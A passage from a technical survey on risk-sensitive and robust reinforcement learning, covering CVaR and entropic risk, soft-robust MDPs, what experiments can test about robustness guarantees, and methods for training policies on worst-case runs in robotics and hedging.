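which is the excess that this step adds. A step costs nothing while the threshold is still out of reach, and its full cost once the run has passed it. The total over a run differs from the original excess only by a term that the policy cannot influence, so the best policy is the same. The new equation has a unique bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded guess. Thresholds outside a known interval have the same values as its end points, which allows the algorithm to work with a finite grid.

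One run of this algorithm also covers every α. The inner problem contains t but not α, so an engineer can solve it once for all thresholds and then find the threshold that suits each α. This does not contradict the impossibility result of Godbout and Durand, which applies to policies that track the level. The drawback is that the state needs an additional continuous variable, and a robot must keep a running total of its costs when it leaves the simulator.

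### Time consistency and the entropic measure

Is there a risk measure for which the static and nested versions agree? The entropic measure ρ_θ(Z) = (1/θ) log E_P[e^(θZ)] is one, because the exponential turns sums into products. For two costs C₁ and C₂, averaging over the second step first gives

ρ_θ(C₁ + C₂) = ρ_θ(C₁ + ρ_θ(C₂)),

where the inner ρ_θ uses the probabilities given the first step. With θ = 1, each fair flip has a risk of log((1 + e)/2), or about 0.62, and both versions give 1.24 for two flips. A plan that is optimal at the start therefore remains optimal later.

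According to Grand-Clément, under fairly general assumptions, a risk measure that works step by step and depends only on the distribution of the total cost must be entropic, if one includes the limits θ → 0 and θ → ∞. These limits, the average and the worst possible cost, are the only coherent measures in the entropic family. Any measure between them therefore lacks a desirable property. Static CVaR is not time-consistent, nested CVaR is not law-invariant, and the entropic measure is not positively homogeneous.

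Discounting complicates the agreement. Since ρ_θ(γZ) = γρ_{γθ}(Z), the entropic risk of a discounted total uses a parameter that shrinks by a factor of γ at every step. With γ = 0.95, the parameter falls below 1% of its initial value after ninety steps, and the agent then behaves almost as if it minimised the average. The best policy therefore depends on time as well as state. Keeping θ fixed at every step removes the need for this time dependence, but the score is then no longer the entropic risk of the discounted total.

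### Soft-robust MDPs

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the duality for convex risk measures, such as the entropic one, to successive decisions. In a soft-robust MDP, the adversary may choose any transition probabilities p at each step but pays a penalty κ(p) that depends on how far they are from the simulator's. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + γ max over p of [ Σ p(s′)V(s′) − κ(p) ] }.

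By Föllmer and Schied's theorem, the inner maximum is a convex risk measure of V(s′). Zhang and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same values and the same optimal policies whenever κ is the conjugate of the risk measure. A penalty that is 0 inside a set and infinite outside it recovers the rectangular robust MDP. A penalty of KL(p‖P)/θ gives the entropic measure at every step. In the coin example with θ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of tails to about 0.73 on each flip. The average cost becomes 1.46, and subtracting the two penalties, which total 0.22, again gives 1.24.

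The penalty in this formulation does not depend on the policy, unlike the penalty in earlier equivalences for nested risk. The two definitions of risk differ only when the policy randomises. Zhang and colleagues take an ordinary average over the policy's random choice of action and apply the risk measure only to what the environment does next. The older definition also treats the policy's randomness as risk, so the adversary's set changes with the policy.

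The choice of definition affects whether training finds the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that following the gradient leads to the best policy under the newer definition, if the algorithm stores a separate probability for every action in every state and can calculate exact gradients. Under the older definition, following the gradient may not reach the best policy even when these conditions hold. The proof does not extend to neural networks, because they do not store a separate probability for every action in every state.

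## What an experiment on the duality can test

No experiment can refute the representation theorem, because it is a statement about sets of probabilities and holds whether or not anyone builds a robot. Papers on learned policies usually claim more than the theorem does. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, gives the envelope of CVaR and then states that optimising CVaR makes a policy robust to model misspecification. That statement combines three claims, any of which can be false:

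- Optimisation: training has actually found a policy with a low risk in the simulator.
- Coverage: the environment where the policy will work lies in the envelope.
- Benefit: in that environment, the cautious policy has a lower average cost than a policy trained to minimise the plain average.

### What follows from coverage

Let R be the real distribution over the runs of a policy, and suppose that no run is more than 1/α times as likely under R as under the simulator's P. Then the policy's real average cost is at most its simulated CVaR. This follows from the theorem, since R belongs to CVaR's envelope, but there is also a direct proof. For any threshold t, the cost Z is at most t + max(Z − t, 0), so

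E_R[Z] ≤ t + E_R[max(Z − t, 0)] ≤ t + (1/α) E_P[max(Z − t, 0)].

The second step uses the bound on the density ratio. Minimizing the right-hand side over t gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.

The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. The CVaR of a policy that minimises average cost limits its real cost in the same way, and minimising CVaR only lowers that limit.

The guarantee also gives a one-sided test of coverage. If the robot's average cost is clearly above the simulated CVaR, the real distribution lies outside the envelope. A lower average does not show that the distribution lies inside, because a policy's average cost can stay below its CVaR even in an environment that the envelope excludes, as with the slightly biased coin in the previous section.

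An engineer can check optimisation in simulation alone. Muni and colleagues generated 10,000 new runs for each policy and compared its CVaR with that of a risk-neutral policy at the same α. The risk-averse policies did better when α was small. This check is useful because some algorithms for static CVaR return the wrong policy and many training objectives only resemble CVaR. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, for example, Zeng and Dixit (2025) train a four-legged robot to maximise its average reward subject to a constraint on CVaR. The constraint's threshold follows a moving average of VaR during training, so the resulting policy may not have the lowest CVaR.

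For some costs, minimising CVaR has no advantage over minimising the average. Suppose a run costs 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and the robot falls with probability p. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives a formula for classifiers that, applied here, makes CVaR the smaller of 1 and p/α. CVaR therefore never decreases as p rises, so the policy that falls least often in the simulator also has the lowest CVaR at every α. If a policy trained on this cost with CVaR is more robust than one trained on the average, the difference must have another cause, perhaps in the details of the training algorithm.

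### A lower worst case can come with a higher cost

Coverage and optimisation together do not guarantee a benefit. Suppose the simulator has two equally likely scenarios. Policy A costs 0 in one and 4 in the other, while policy B costs 3 in both. At α = 1/2, A has a CVaR of 4 and B has a CVaR of 3, so minimising CVaR selects B.

If the second scenario has probability q, the average cost is 4q for A and 3 for B. The envelope at α = 1/2 allows a density ratio of up to 2, so it contains every q from 0 to 1 and is certain to cover the true value. B has the lowest CVaR, yet A has a lower average cost whenever q is below 0.75, which is three quarters of the possible values. The guarantee only bounds the average cost, at 4 for A and 3 for B.

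In any such comparison, each policy has at least one distribution in the envelope where it does no worse than the other. Let A minimise the average under P and let B minimise CVaR, with outcomes defined as the simulator's random draws, so that one distribution applies to both policies. Under P itself, A cannot do worse than B. Now let Q be the distribution in the envelope that is worst for A. Then

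E_Q[Z^B] ≤ CVaR_α(Z^B) ≤ CVaR_α(Z^A) = E_Q[Z^A],

so B cannot do worse than A under Q. In the example, A wins by 1 at q = 0.5 and B wins by 1 at q = 1. An experimenter who reports a single test environment may thus have decided the winner by choosing it. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test problems for robust reinforcement learning, gives a similar warning that the size and type of disturbance can significantly change how algorithms compare.

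Coverage implies benefit in one case, when A's real average cost is higher than B's simulated CVaR. B's real average cost cannot exceed that CVaR, so B must be better.

### Long runs weaken the guarantee

Small errors compound over a run, as with the slightly biased coin. A factor of 1.01 per step grows to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, which take Zeng and Dixit's robot 20 seconds at 50 commands per second. The table lists the constant factor per step that each α allows.

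| α | Whole run | Per step, 10 steps | Per step, 100 steps | Per step, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.072 | 1.0070 | 1.0007 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.259 | 1.0233 | 1.0023 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.585 | 1.0471 | 1.0046 |

Reducing α to 1/21,000 would restore the guarantee, but it would make CVaR very hard to estimate, because even 2.1 million simulated runs would leave only 100 in the tail. For many policies, CVaR would also be close to the worst possible cost.

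The strict condition can be too pessimistic, however, because it applies even to runs that almost never happen. Suppose costs lie between 0 and M, and a real run has a density ratio above 1/α with probability ε. The runs within the limit contribute at most CVaR to the average, and the others contribute at most εM, so

E_R[Z] ≤ CVaR_α(Z) + εM.

With 1,000 flips of the biased coin, the run of all tails has a ratio far above 10, the limit for α = 0.1, but the chance that a real run exceeds this limit is less than one in a billion. CVaR at 0.1 is therefore a safe limit in practice.

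A steady push on a robot is more serious. Suppose the simulator adds normally distributed noise to the robot's sideways speed at every step, and in reality a steady push shifts the mean of that noise by a tenth of its standard deviation. After 1,000 steps, about 80% of real runs have a density ratio above 10, so the second bound is of little use.

In a deterministic simulator, even a tiny error violates the condition for every α, because a slightly heavier torso leads to a next state that has probability zero under P.

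Chow and colleagues tested robustness to modelling errors by training a simulated vehicle on one map and then moving some of the obstacles to neighbouring cells. A collision in a cell that was free on the original map has probability zero under that map, so their theorem about CVaR does not cover the test. A cautious route may still help because it keeps the vehicle farther from obstacles wherever they are, but this benefit would depend on the map and could be smaller on a different one.

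### A risk measure over the simulator's parameters

The engineer can avoid the compounding by treating the unknown mass as random. She draws a mass at the start of each run, finds the policy's average cost for each mass, and applies CVaR to those averages. The adversary now reweights masses instead of transitions. Since there is only one draw per run, α = 0.1 lets the adversary raise the probability of a mass by at most a factor of 10, whether the run has ten steps or a thousand. It also no longer matters that the physics is deterministic once the mass is known.

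Domain randomisation, a common way to train robots, also draws the simulator's parameters once per run, as *RobustRLlib* (2026) describes, but it usually minimises the plain average over runs. EPOpt trains on the worst runs, while RAMU applies a risk measure to sampled changes in the next state.

Coverage now depends on the distribution from which the engineer draws the masses. If that distribution is uniform between 3 and 9 and α = 0.1, the guarantee covers a fleet of robots whose masses are spread evenly over any interval in that range of length 0.6 or more, because no mass is then more than ten times as likely as in the simulator. It doesn't strictly cover a single robot with a mass of 7, since a continuous distribution gives any exact value probability zero. For a single robot, the engineer knows only that at most a tenth of the simulated masses have an average cost above the CVaR. She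 must either assume that her robot's mass is not one of them or show that the cost changes slowly with mass.

A small enough α covers every simulator in a finite list. *DORO* (2021) shows that if the training data mix several groups, CVaR with α equal to the smallest group's share is an upper bound on the average loss in every group. For five equally likely simulators, this means α = 0.2. CVaR over the five average costs then equals the highest of them, so it is no longer a compromise between the average and the worst case.

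The parts of the simulator that the engineer did not randomise also have to be accurate. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) makes this point about statistical predictions across several environments. Even if the training data include an environment with a particular shift, the guarantee may not bound the error there, because the noise in that environment can differ from the average noise in training. Similarly, a robot trained with many different masses may still fall if the simulator models contact with the floor incorrectly.

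### What a sound test reports

To test whether a risk measure helps, an experiment needs a risk-neutral control trained on the same data with the same method. For example, the method in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible models and applies a risk measure to it. In a coin-tossing problem and an inventory problem, CVaR over the models led to lower costs in changed environments than the plain average over the same models. But in the coin problem, the plain-average version already had an advantage over conventional Q-learning, which keeps no distribution over models. Comparing the CVaR version with Q-learning alone would have attributed to CVaR an improvement that came partly from the Bayesian approach.

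Zeng and Dixit also include such a control. They trained policies at five values of α from 0.05 to 0.75 and a risk-neutral policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same simulated environment. For each value they trained ten policies from different random seeds, then ran every policy 1,000 times in each of eight changed simulations. The policy at α = 0.05 averaged nearly twice the reward of PPO when motor commands were delayed by 0.05 seconds. But α = 0.25 did best with changed friction, and PPO did best on a 20-degree slope. If they had tested only α = 0.05, or only the delay, their results would have supported a much simpler and less accurate conclusion.

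They also measured how much reward the robot gives up by being cautious when nothing goes wrong. On flat ground, the physical robot earned 1.05 units of reward per second at α = 0.05 and 1.35 with PPO, a loss of 22%. Any report of a robust policy should include this loss, because a robot that hardly moves is also hard to knock over. When comparing two robust methods, it helps to set them to the same nominal performance first. Gotoh and colleagues do this for investment portfolios by choosing the radius of each ball so that both portfolios have a CVaR of about 5.91 on the historical data. They then compare how sensitive the portfolios are to errors, and find that each method does best by its own measure of sensitivity.

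A report should also state which test environments lie inside the envelope. An experimenter can create shifts inside it by reweighting the simulator's own runs, with no run receiving more than 1/α times its original weight. If a policy's average cost under such a shift exceeds its CVaR, there is a programming error or too little data. Shifts outside the envelope show what happens when the guarantee does not apply. Zeng and Dixit trained all their policies on flat ground, so the slope and the rough terrain produced runs that the training simulator never would. They consider the setting with changed motor gains close to training, but its gains were drawn from between 10 and 50, compared with 22 to 27 in training. If the draws were uniform, seven eighths of them fell outside the training range. The improvements Zeng and Dixit found are evidence of benefit, but the duality did not guarantee them.

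Finally, a report should give the simulated CVaR next to the cost observed in the new environment. Suppose a cautious policy has a simulated CVaR of 6.5 but costs 8 on the real robot, where the risk-neutral policy costs 12. Caution has helped, but coverage has failed because the real cost exceeds the simulated CVaR, so the engineer should not rely on 6.5 for the next robot.

### Computing the worst case after training

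The bound can use a different risk measure from the training. In *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, Sakuma (July 2026) computed a worst case for neural networks that trade stocks. A bank that has sold an option on a stock can offset much of its risk by holding some of the stock and adjusting the amount as the price changes. Trading costs money, so the bank needs a reserve. Sakuma trained the networks on simulated prices to minimise the CVaR of the final hedging loss at α = 0.05, plus penalties for trading. With the networks fixed, Sakuma then calculated the reserve as the highest average cost over a Kullback-Leibler ball around a sample of 5,000 new price paths.

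This reserve is the EVaR of C, the total cost along a path, when every path in the sample is equally likely. The study's radii of 0.005 and 0.006 correspond to α values of about 0.995 and 0.994. These balls are small, so even at a radius of 0.006 the adversary can raise the probability of a 5% event to only about 7.6%.

The cost C includes trading, borrowing and collateral, and a single adversary reweights the paths for all three. By subadditivity, separate worst cases for the three would add up to at least as much, because the worst-case distribution could differ for each.

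The reserve alone would be a poor way to choose a policy, because a bank that never hedges has almost no trading costs but the CVaR of its hedging loss is 7 to 10.6 times that of a conventional trading rule. Sakuma therefore limits this CVaR and looks for the lowest reserve among policies that meet the limit. Under the strictest limit, a network that skips small trades needed 4.2% less reserve than the conventional rule in the least liquid of three simulated markets, and its reserve was lower in all 20 test samples. In the two more liquid markets, adjusted versions of conventional rules did better than the networks.

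The study computes a bound but does not test coverage. Its test paths come from the same market model as the paths Sakuma used to select the policies, so they cannot show whether a real market lies within the ball. The radii come from an earlier study with a narrower definition of cost. The limit on hedging losses applies only under the nominal distribution. All the networks were trained with CVaR, so the study cannot show whether that objective helped.

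An engineer who has no basis for choosing a radius can start from the highest acceptable cost instead. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) proposes this for predictive models and looks for the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If a cost of 3 is acceptable in the earlier two-scenario example, policy A is acceptable for α as low as 2/3, where the second scenario's probability can rise to 0.75. The estimate becomes less reliable as α approaches 0 because fewer runs determine it. Long runs require such small values.

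## Training on the worst outcomes of one simulator

Training must first find a policy with low risk in the simulator, which is hard for neural networks. A network can have many thousands of weights, so an engineer cannot search all policies for the one with the lowest CVaR. Instead, she improves the weights in small steps. Each step requires the gradient of CVaR, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises CVaR fastest, and she moves the weights in the opposite direction.

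### From sampled runs to a gradient

Let φ be the weights of the network and π_φ(a | s) the probability that it chooses action a in state s. For a single run, define

G = ∇ log π_φ(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π_φ(a₁ | s₁) + …,

which is the direction that makes the actions of that run more likely. The simulator's transition probabilities do not depend on φ, so they do not appear in G. The gradient of the plain average cost is E_P[G·Z], and moving against it makes the actions of expensive runs rarer.

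The gradient of static CVaR follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which minimises t + (1/α) E_P[max(Z − t, 0)] over t. At the minimum, a small change in t has no first-order effect. One can therefore hold t at the VaR and differentiate only the expectation:

∇CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) E_P[G · max(Z − t, 0)].

Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy N times in the simulator and record Z and G for each run.
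2. Sort the costs and find t, the cost that a share α of the runs exceed.
3. Give each run beyond t the weight (Z − t)/(αN) and every other run the weight 0.
4. Add up the weighted directions G and move φ a small distance the opposite way.

The weight contains Z − t because the tail always holds the same share of runs. If the policy stops producing a run with cost 10, a run at the edge of the tail, with cost t, takes its place, so the tail's total cost falls by only 10 − t. In ordinary training, subtracting a constant from every cost does not change the expected gradient, and engineers do it only to reduce noise, but here leaving out t would give the wrong gradient.

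*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula as a special case of a gradient for all coherent measures. The paper writes it as an average over the runs beyond t, which is correct only if those runs are exactly a fraction α of all runs. For the fast gait at α = 0.3, only the fall exceeds the VaR of 3, and its probability is 0.2, so the paper's version gives 1.5 times the correct gradient. The error does little harm in practice because it rescales the gradient step without changing its direction.

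### Weights for any coherent measure

For a general coherent measure, the weights come from the adversary's problem. Let ξ be the density ratio of the worst distribution in the envelope, and let t now be the multiplier for the condition that its probabilities add up to 1. The formula of Tamar and colleagues is

∇ρ(Z) = E_P[ξ · G · (Z − t)] − corrections.

The corrections account for changes in the envelope's limits as the policy changes P. For CVaR, the limits on ξ are 0 and 1/α under every policy, so the corrections are zero. The worst ξ is 1/α beyond t and 0 below it, which gives the earlier formula again. For EVaR, the limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on P, so a correction remains. With it included, each run's weight is proportional to e^(θZ), where θ attains the infimum in EVaR's definition. For the fast gait at α = 0.4, the run with the lowest Z has about one thirty-fifth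 of the fall's weight, whereas CVaR would give it no weight.

When no formula for ξ is available, the algorithm treats the N sampled runs as the only possible outcomes, each with probability 1/N, and finds the adversary's worst weights by solving a convex program with one unknown per run. The solver also returns the multipliers used in the gradient formula. Tamar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the estimated risk and its gradient converge to the true ones as N grows.

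One experiment tested the method on an agent that invests in one of three assets. The first has an average return of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 6. The third never returns less than 1 and averages 3, but its occasional huge gains make its variance infinite. An agent that maximised the average chose the second asset. An agent penalised for standard deviation chose the first, even though the third is better than the first at every quantile, which is a mistake that monotonicity rules out. Penalising only deviations below the average, which gives a coherent measure, led to the third. The returns had the same distributions in training and testing, so the experiment tests only optimisation.

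### Few runs in the tail

At α = 0.05, only five runs in a batch of 100 affect the gradient, and the other 95 only help to locate t. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) measures how inefficiently a risk measure uses runs by the average squared weight it gives to outcomes. For CVaR this is 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05. Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives a rough effective sample size, again five for the batch of 100. An equal mixture of the plain average and CVaR at 0.05 has a factor of 5.75, so it uses the same runs more efficiently but is less cautious.

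The sample estimate of the CVaR also tends to be too low, because t is fitted to the same runs that are used to compute the estimate. With the fast gait, α = 0.2 and five runs per batch, the estimate is the highest cost in the batch. The true CVaR is 10, but about a third of batches contain no fall, and their estimates are at most 3. Those batches also give the policy no information about how to avoid falling.

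Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use less extreme runs to estimate the far tail. They choose a threshold u well below the VaR and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for large values, to the amounts by which costs exceed u. If the fit has shape k and scale b, then

CVaR_α(Z) ≈ u + b/(1 − k) · [1 + (sᵏ − 1)/k], where s = P(Z > u)/α.

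With 10,000 runs and α = 0.001, only ten runs lie in the tail. If 5% of the costs exceed u, 500 runs contribute to the fit. For k close to 0, the estimate is u + b(1 + log 50), or about u + 4.9b. The expression is differentiable, so ordinary neural-network software can compute its gradient while holding u fixed.

In a simulated hedging problem with rare extreme price movements, policies trained this way lost less in extreme scenarios than policies trained on the sample CVaR, and behaved much like them under normal conditions. Both methods minimise CVaR, so the comparison tests how well each one optimises it. The improvement depends on the tail having the assumed shape. The algorithm tests the fit and uses the sample CVaR instead if the test rejects it, but with few large costs such a test can easily miss a bad fit. The method may suit robot costs less well than market losses, because a fixed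 penalty for falling gives many runs nearly the same cost.

### When the tail contains only failures

A larger batch does not help if all the runs in the tail have the same cost. Suppose a network only chooses a gait at the start of each run, the fast one with probability p and the slow one otherwise. The fast gait leads to a fall in one run out of five, at a cost of 10, and the slow gait always has a cost of 4. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs are all falls whenever p is above 0.5. CVaR and VaR are then both 10, so every excess Z − t in the tail is zero and the gradient vanishes. Below 0.5, CVaR is 4 + 12p, and training would lead to the slow gait. But a network that starts at p = 0.9 has no gradient. It falls about 18 times in a batch of 100 runs, so the worst ten are nearly always all falls.

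The gradient is exactly zero because every fall receives the same penalty. If the penalties differed slightly, the weights would be proportional to those small differences and learning would be very slow. The network produces many successful runs from which it could learn to do better, but their weight is zero.

Adding the plain average to the objective makes training worse in this example. The average is 3.2 for the fast gait and 4 for the slow one, so the only remaining gradient pushes p towards 1. EVaR at α = 0.1 also stalls, since it equals the maximum cost once the worst outcome has a probability of at least α. Starting with a larger α and reducing it during training does work. At p = 0.9, any α between 0.18 and 0.46 pushes the network towards the slow gait. Once p is below 0.5, CVaR at 0.1 also has a useful gradient. But an α above 0.46 pushes the network towards the fast gait, so the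 schedule needs tuning.

### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Distributional reinforcement learning uses every step of every run instead of discarding the good runs. For every state and action, a network predicts the distribution of the remaining cost, often as a list of quantiles. After a step that costs c and leads to s′, the algorithm adjusts the prediction towards the distribution of c plus γ times the remaining cost predicted from s′. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the worst tenth of the predicted quantiles.

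Selecting the action with the lowest predicted CVaR at every state does not minimise static CVaR, because the right threshold depends on the cost so far. Cherrat and colleagues therefore include the accumulated profit or loss in the state. They first learn the distribution of a policy's final result, then apply the risk measure by weighting the quantiles, so one learned distribution can serve several levels of α.

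To improve the policy, they replace the risk measure with an expected cost that has the same value and gradient at the current policy and is never lower than the risk at any other policy. For CVaR, holding the threshold t fixed in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives such a cost. Training then alternates between solving an ordinary average-cost problem and updating t. In their simulated hedging problems, direct policy search came within 2% of reference solutions from dynamic programming. This is good evidence that the search optimises well in problems small enough to have reference solutions. But the alternation can stall. With t = 10 in the two-gait example, no run exceeds the threshold under any policy, so all policies look equally good. Solving the problem for every threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott's method does, would find the better solution at t = 4.

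### Can the learned distributions be trusted?

Such a network's predictions can be wrong even in the simulator where it trained. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) compared predictions with simulated outcomes in three small video games, Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix. The comparison covered 33 training runs of three well-known algorithms, QR-DQN, C51 and IQN, which represent the distribution in different ways.

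The audit focused on states where the network predicts a trade-off between its two best actions, meaning that one is better at some quantiles and the other at others. The choice of risk measure can change the ranking of the two actions only in those states. Prasad saved the state of the game, forced each action in turn and played on 2,000 times, with new random numbers each time. The audit counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the simulated outcomes could plausibly support.

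The table gives the results for QR-DQN. Its second column covers the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs. The last two columns cover only the 27 to 35 of these states per game where the simulated outcomes show a clear difference in CVaR at α = 0.1.

| Game | Trade-offs refuted | Safer action has the better predicted CVaR | Safer action has the better predicted average |
|---|---|---|---|
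| Breakout | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 84% | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 66% | 52% | 48% |

The simulated outcomes confirmed no trade-offs in any of the 735 audited QR-DQN states. The correlation between predicted and simulated trade-offs was close to zero in all three games. The simulated outcomes refuted 79% of the largest predicted trade-offs, and 81% when Prasad shuffled the predictions at random among the audited states, so the network had located the risk no better than chance. In a fifth of the most strongly flagged Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 continuations ended identically, yet the network predicted different risks for the two actions.

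An audit that never confirms a trade-off might be faulty, so Prasad built a corridor where each step offers a sure reward or a fair gamble with the same average, and where the observation shows the size of the gamble. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs in the corridor, and the correlation was 0.92. The algorithm can thus learn risks that are large and visible. The three games apparently contain few real trade-offs between the best actions, so the audit mainly measures false alarms there. It does not show how well the networks would do in a complicated task with many real trade-offs.

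Training for CVaR at α = 0.25 did not help, since between 88% and 98% of the largest predicted trade-offs were still false. Averaging five networks reduced the false share from 95% to 57% in Asterix but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Rescaling the predictions removed the errors only by shrinking the largest trade-offs so much that none of the real ones would have been detected.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, but its controls are unusually careful. It tests only optimisation, because the games did not change after training. Its results imply that the CVaR in the duality's guarantee should come from new simulated runs of the finished policy, because a network's own prediction of its CVaR is not a safe upper bound.

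### Moved obstacles on a grid

Chow and colleagues (2015) ran an early test of risk-averse policies in a changed environment. Their simulated vehicle crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and a collision carries a penalty of 40 and ends the run. With probability 0.05, a move takes the vehicle to a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one. The team computed one policy for α = 0.11 and a risk-neutral control on the original map, using their tracked-level algorithm instead of a neural network. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability one half.

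Over 20 altered maps with 20 runs each, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious policy five times. On successful runs, the average cost was 18.137 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.878 for the cautious one, a difference of 4%. This difference understates how much longer the cautious policy's route was, because discounting at γ = 0.95 means late moves add little to the total cost. The two costs correspond to roughly 46 and 56 moves.

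The experiment shows a large benefit, with a failure rate of about 1% instead of 30% or more. It does not test coverage, because the altered maps lie outside the envelope, and it does not establish optimisation, because the tracked-level algorithm can miss the best policy. The random moves during training probably explain the result. They already made it risky to pass close to an obstacle, so caution about them also protected the vehicle from collisions caused by the altered maps. An error that blocked the longer route would not have been related to the training noise in this way.

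### Generating bad runs from a learned model

A policy could learn from many more bad runs if a model generated them on purpose. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data through a series of small corrections. Here the data are whole runs of a robot. Training alternates between four tasks:

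1. The current policy collects runs in the simulator.
2. The diffusion model learns to imitate them, and a second network learns to predict their total reward.
3. The diffusion model generates new runs, and at each correction the algorithm shifts them slightly towards lower predicted reward.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy on these generated runs.

The last task needs no quantile and discards nothing, because the generated runs are already worse than average.

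The size of the shift depends on α and is meant to keep the adversary inside the envelope of CVaR, where no run becomes more than 1/α times as likely. But the paper's proof covers the density ratio only at the centre of each shifted correction. The corrections follow a normal distribution, so some land farther out, where the ratio is higher. The chosen shift does guarantee a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most −log α between the shifted and unshifted runs, since the divergences of the separate corrections add up to that amount. The adversary therefore stays inside the envelope of EVaR at the same α, which is larger than CVaR's, but it may not find the worst distribution in either.

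The experiments used five simulated robot tasks. Every policy trained for 1.5 million steps, and the researchers then varied body mass, friction, gravity or motor strength. The new method builds on PolyGRAD, the most informative control, which generates runs without the adversarial shift. According to the paper's plots, the adversarial version matched or beat the controls, including conventional algorithms that had twice as much data, in most of the changed environments.

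Part of this advantage may come from better training in general. In the unchanged Walker task, the adversarial method earned an average reward of 4,358 and PolyGRAD, which is risk-neutral, earned 3,489. If both had found the best policy for their objective, PolyGRAD's average could not have been lower. Chance may also have played a part, since PolyGRAD's standard error was 457. The one-legged hopper gives a cleaner comparison. PolyGRAD was slightly ahead in the unchanged task, with 3,347 against 3,280, but lost more reward when the physics changed, as one would expect if the bad runs themselves made the adversarial method's policy more robust.

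The study therefore tests benefit, with a good control, but it does not test coverage, because a heavier body in a deterministic simulator lies outside the envelope for every α. Performance fell in some tasks when the changes were extreme. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model generates difficult runs that are still plausible under the original physics, and these are unlikely to resemble runs under very different physics.

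### Static and nested risk in a hedging problem

All the policies so far in this section respond to a risk measure of the total cost or a close variant of it. Training on nested risk is harder because it requires the risk of the next step at every state. The method of Tamar and colleagues samples several possible next states from each state a run visits, which soon requires a lot of computation. Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, instead train a network with a scoring function, a penalty whose average is lowest when the prediction is correct. Squared error is such a function for the mean. CVaR has no scoring function on its own, but VaR and CVaR have one together, so one network can learn both from one observed next state at a time.

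Scoring functions that react strongly to extreme costs gave the most accurate estimates when there were enough such costs to learn from. At more extreme levels, where tail observations are scarcer, functions whose gradients level off were more stable. Zhang and Godin also add a constant to the predicted values during training. This moves the predictions to a region where the scoring function is more strongly curved and, by translation invariance, does not change which policy is best. Without the constant, training was unstable or diverged.

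Two policies hedge a one-year option on a basket of stocks through daily trades. One minimises nested CVaR and the other minimises static CVaR of the final hedging error. The static policy had the lower risk over the full year, as expected if training worked, because it minimises that risk directly. Over shorter periods, the nested policy had consistently lower risk. Its risk also fell steadily as expiry approached, whereas the static policy's risk rose.

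The same conflict appeared in Gagne and Dayan's example, where a plan that was optimal at the start looked wrong once the agent reached the choice. Static training rewards reducing a later risk only as far as that risk affects the tail of the whole year. The resulting policy may be a poor choice for a trader who takes over the position after nine months and cares about the three that remain. The comparison tests optimisation under two objectives in one simulated market. It does not test coverage, or benefit in a market that behaves differently, so it gives no reason to think that nested training would cope better with a wrong market model. The finding is more relevant to a robot that may have to resume a half-finished task than to one that always runs from start to finish.

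## Training on the worst members of a family of simulators

The policies in the previous section trained against bad luck inside a single simulator. The risk measure can instead range over many simulators, as in the earlier example where the engineer drew the robot's mass at random for each run. Suppose she draws a simulator m from a distribution μ, and J(m) is the policy's average cost in that simulator. By the representation theorem,

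CVaR_α(J) = max over ν of Σ ν(m)J(m), with ν(m) ≤ μ(m)/α for every m.

The adversary can now reweight the simulators, but it cannot change the probabilities of slips and sensor errors within each one. At α = 1 it cannot reweight them either, so the objective is the average over simulators, which is domain randomisation. The guarantee then covers only a fleet of robots that vary exactly as the simulators do.

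### Keeping the worst tenth of the runs

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2016, is an early method of this kind for neural networks. For the one-legged hopper, it varies the torso's mass, the friction of the ground, the damping of the foot joint and the inertia of the joints. The mass follows a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. Each round of training has four steps:

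1. Draw 240 sets of parameters.
2. Run the current policy once in each of the 240 simulators, for up to 1,000 steps.
3. At α = 0.1, keep the 24 runs with the lowest rewards.
4. Update the policy on those runs alone, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The first hundred rounds train on all the runs. Using a small α from the start made learning unstable, because a policy trained only on its worst runs rarely learns how to succeed.

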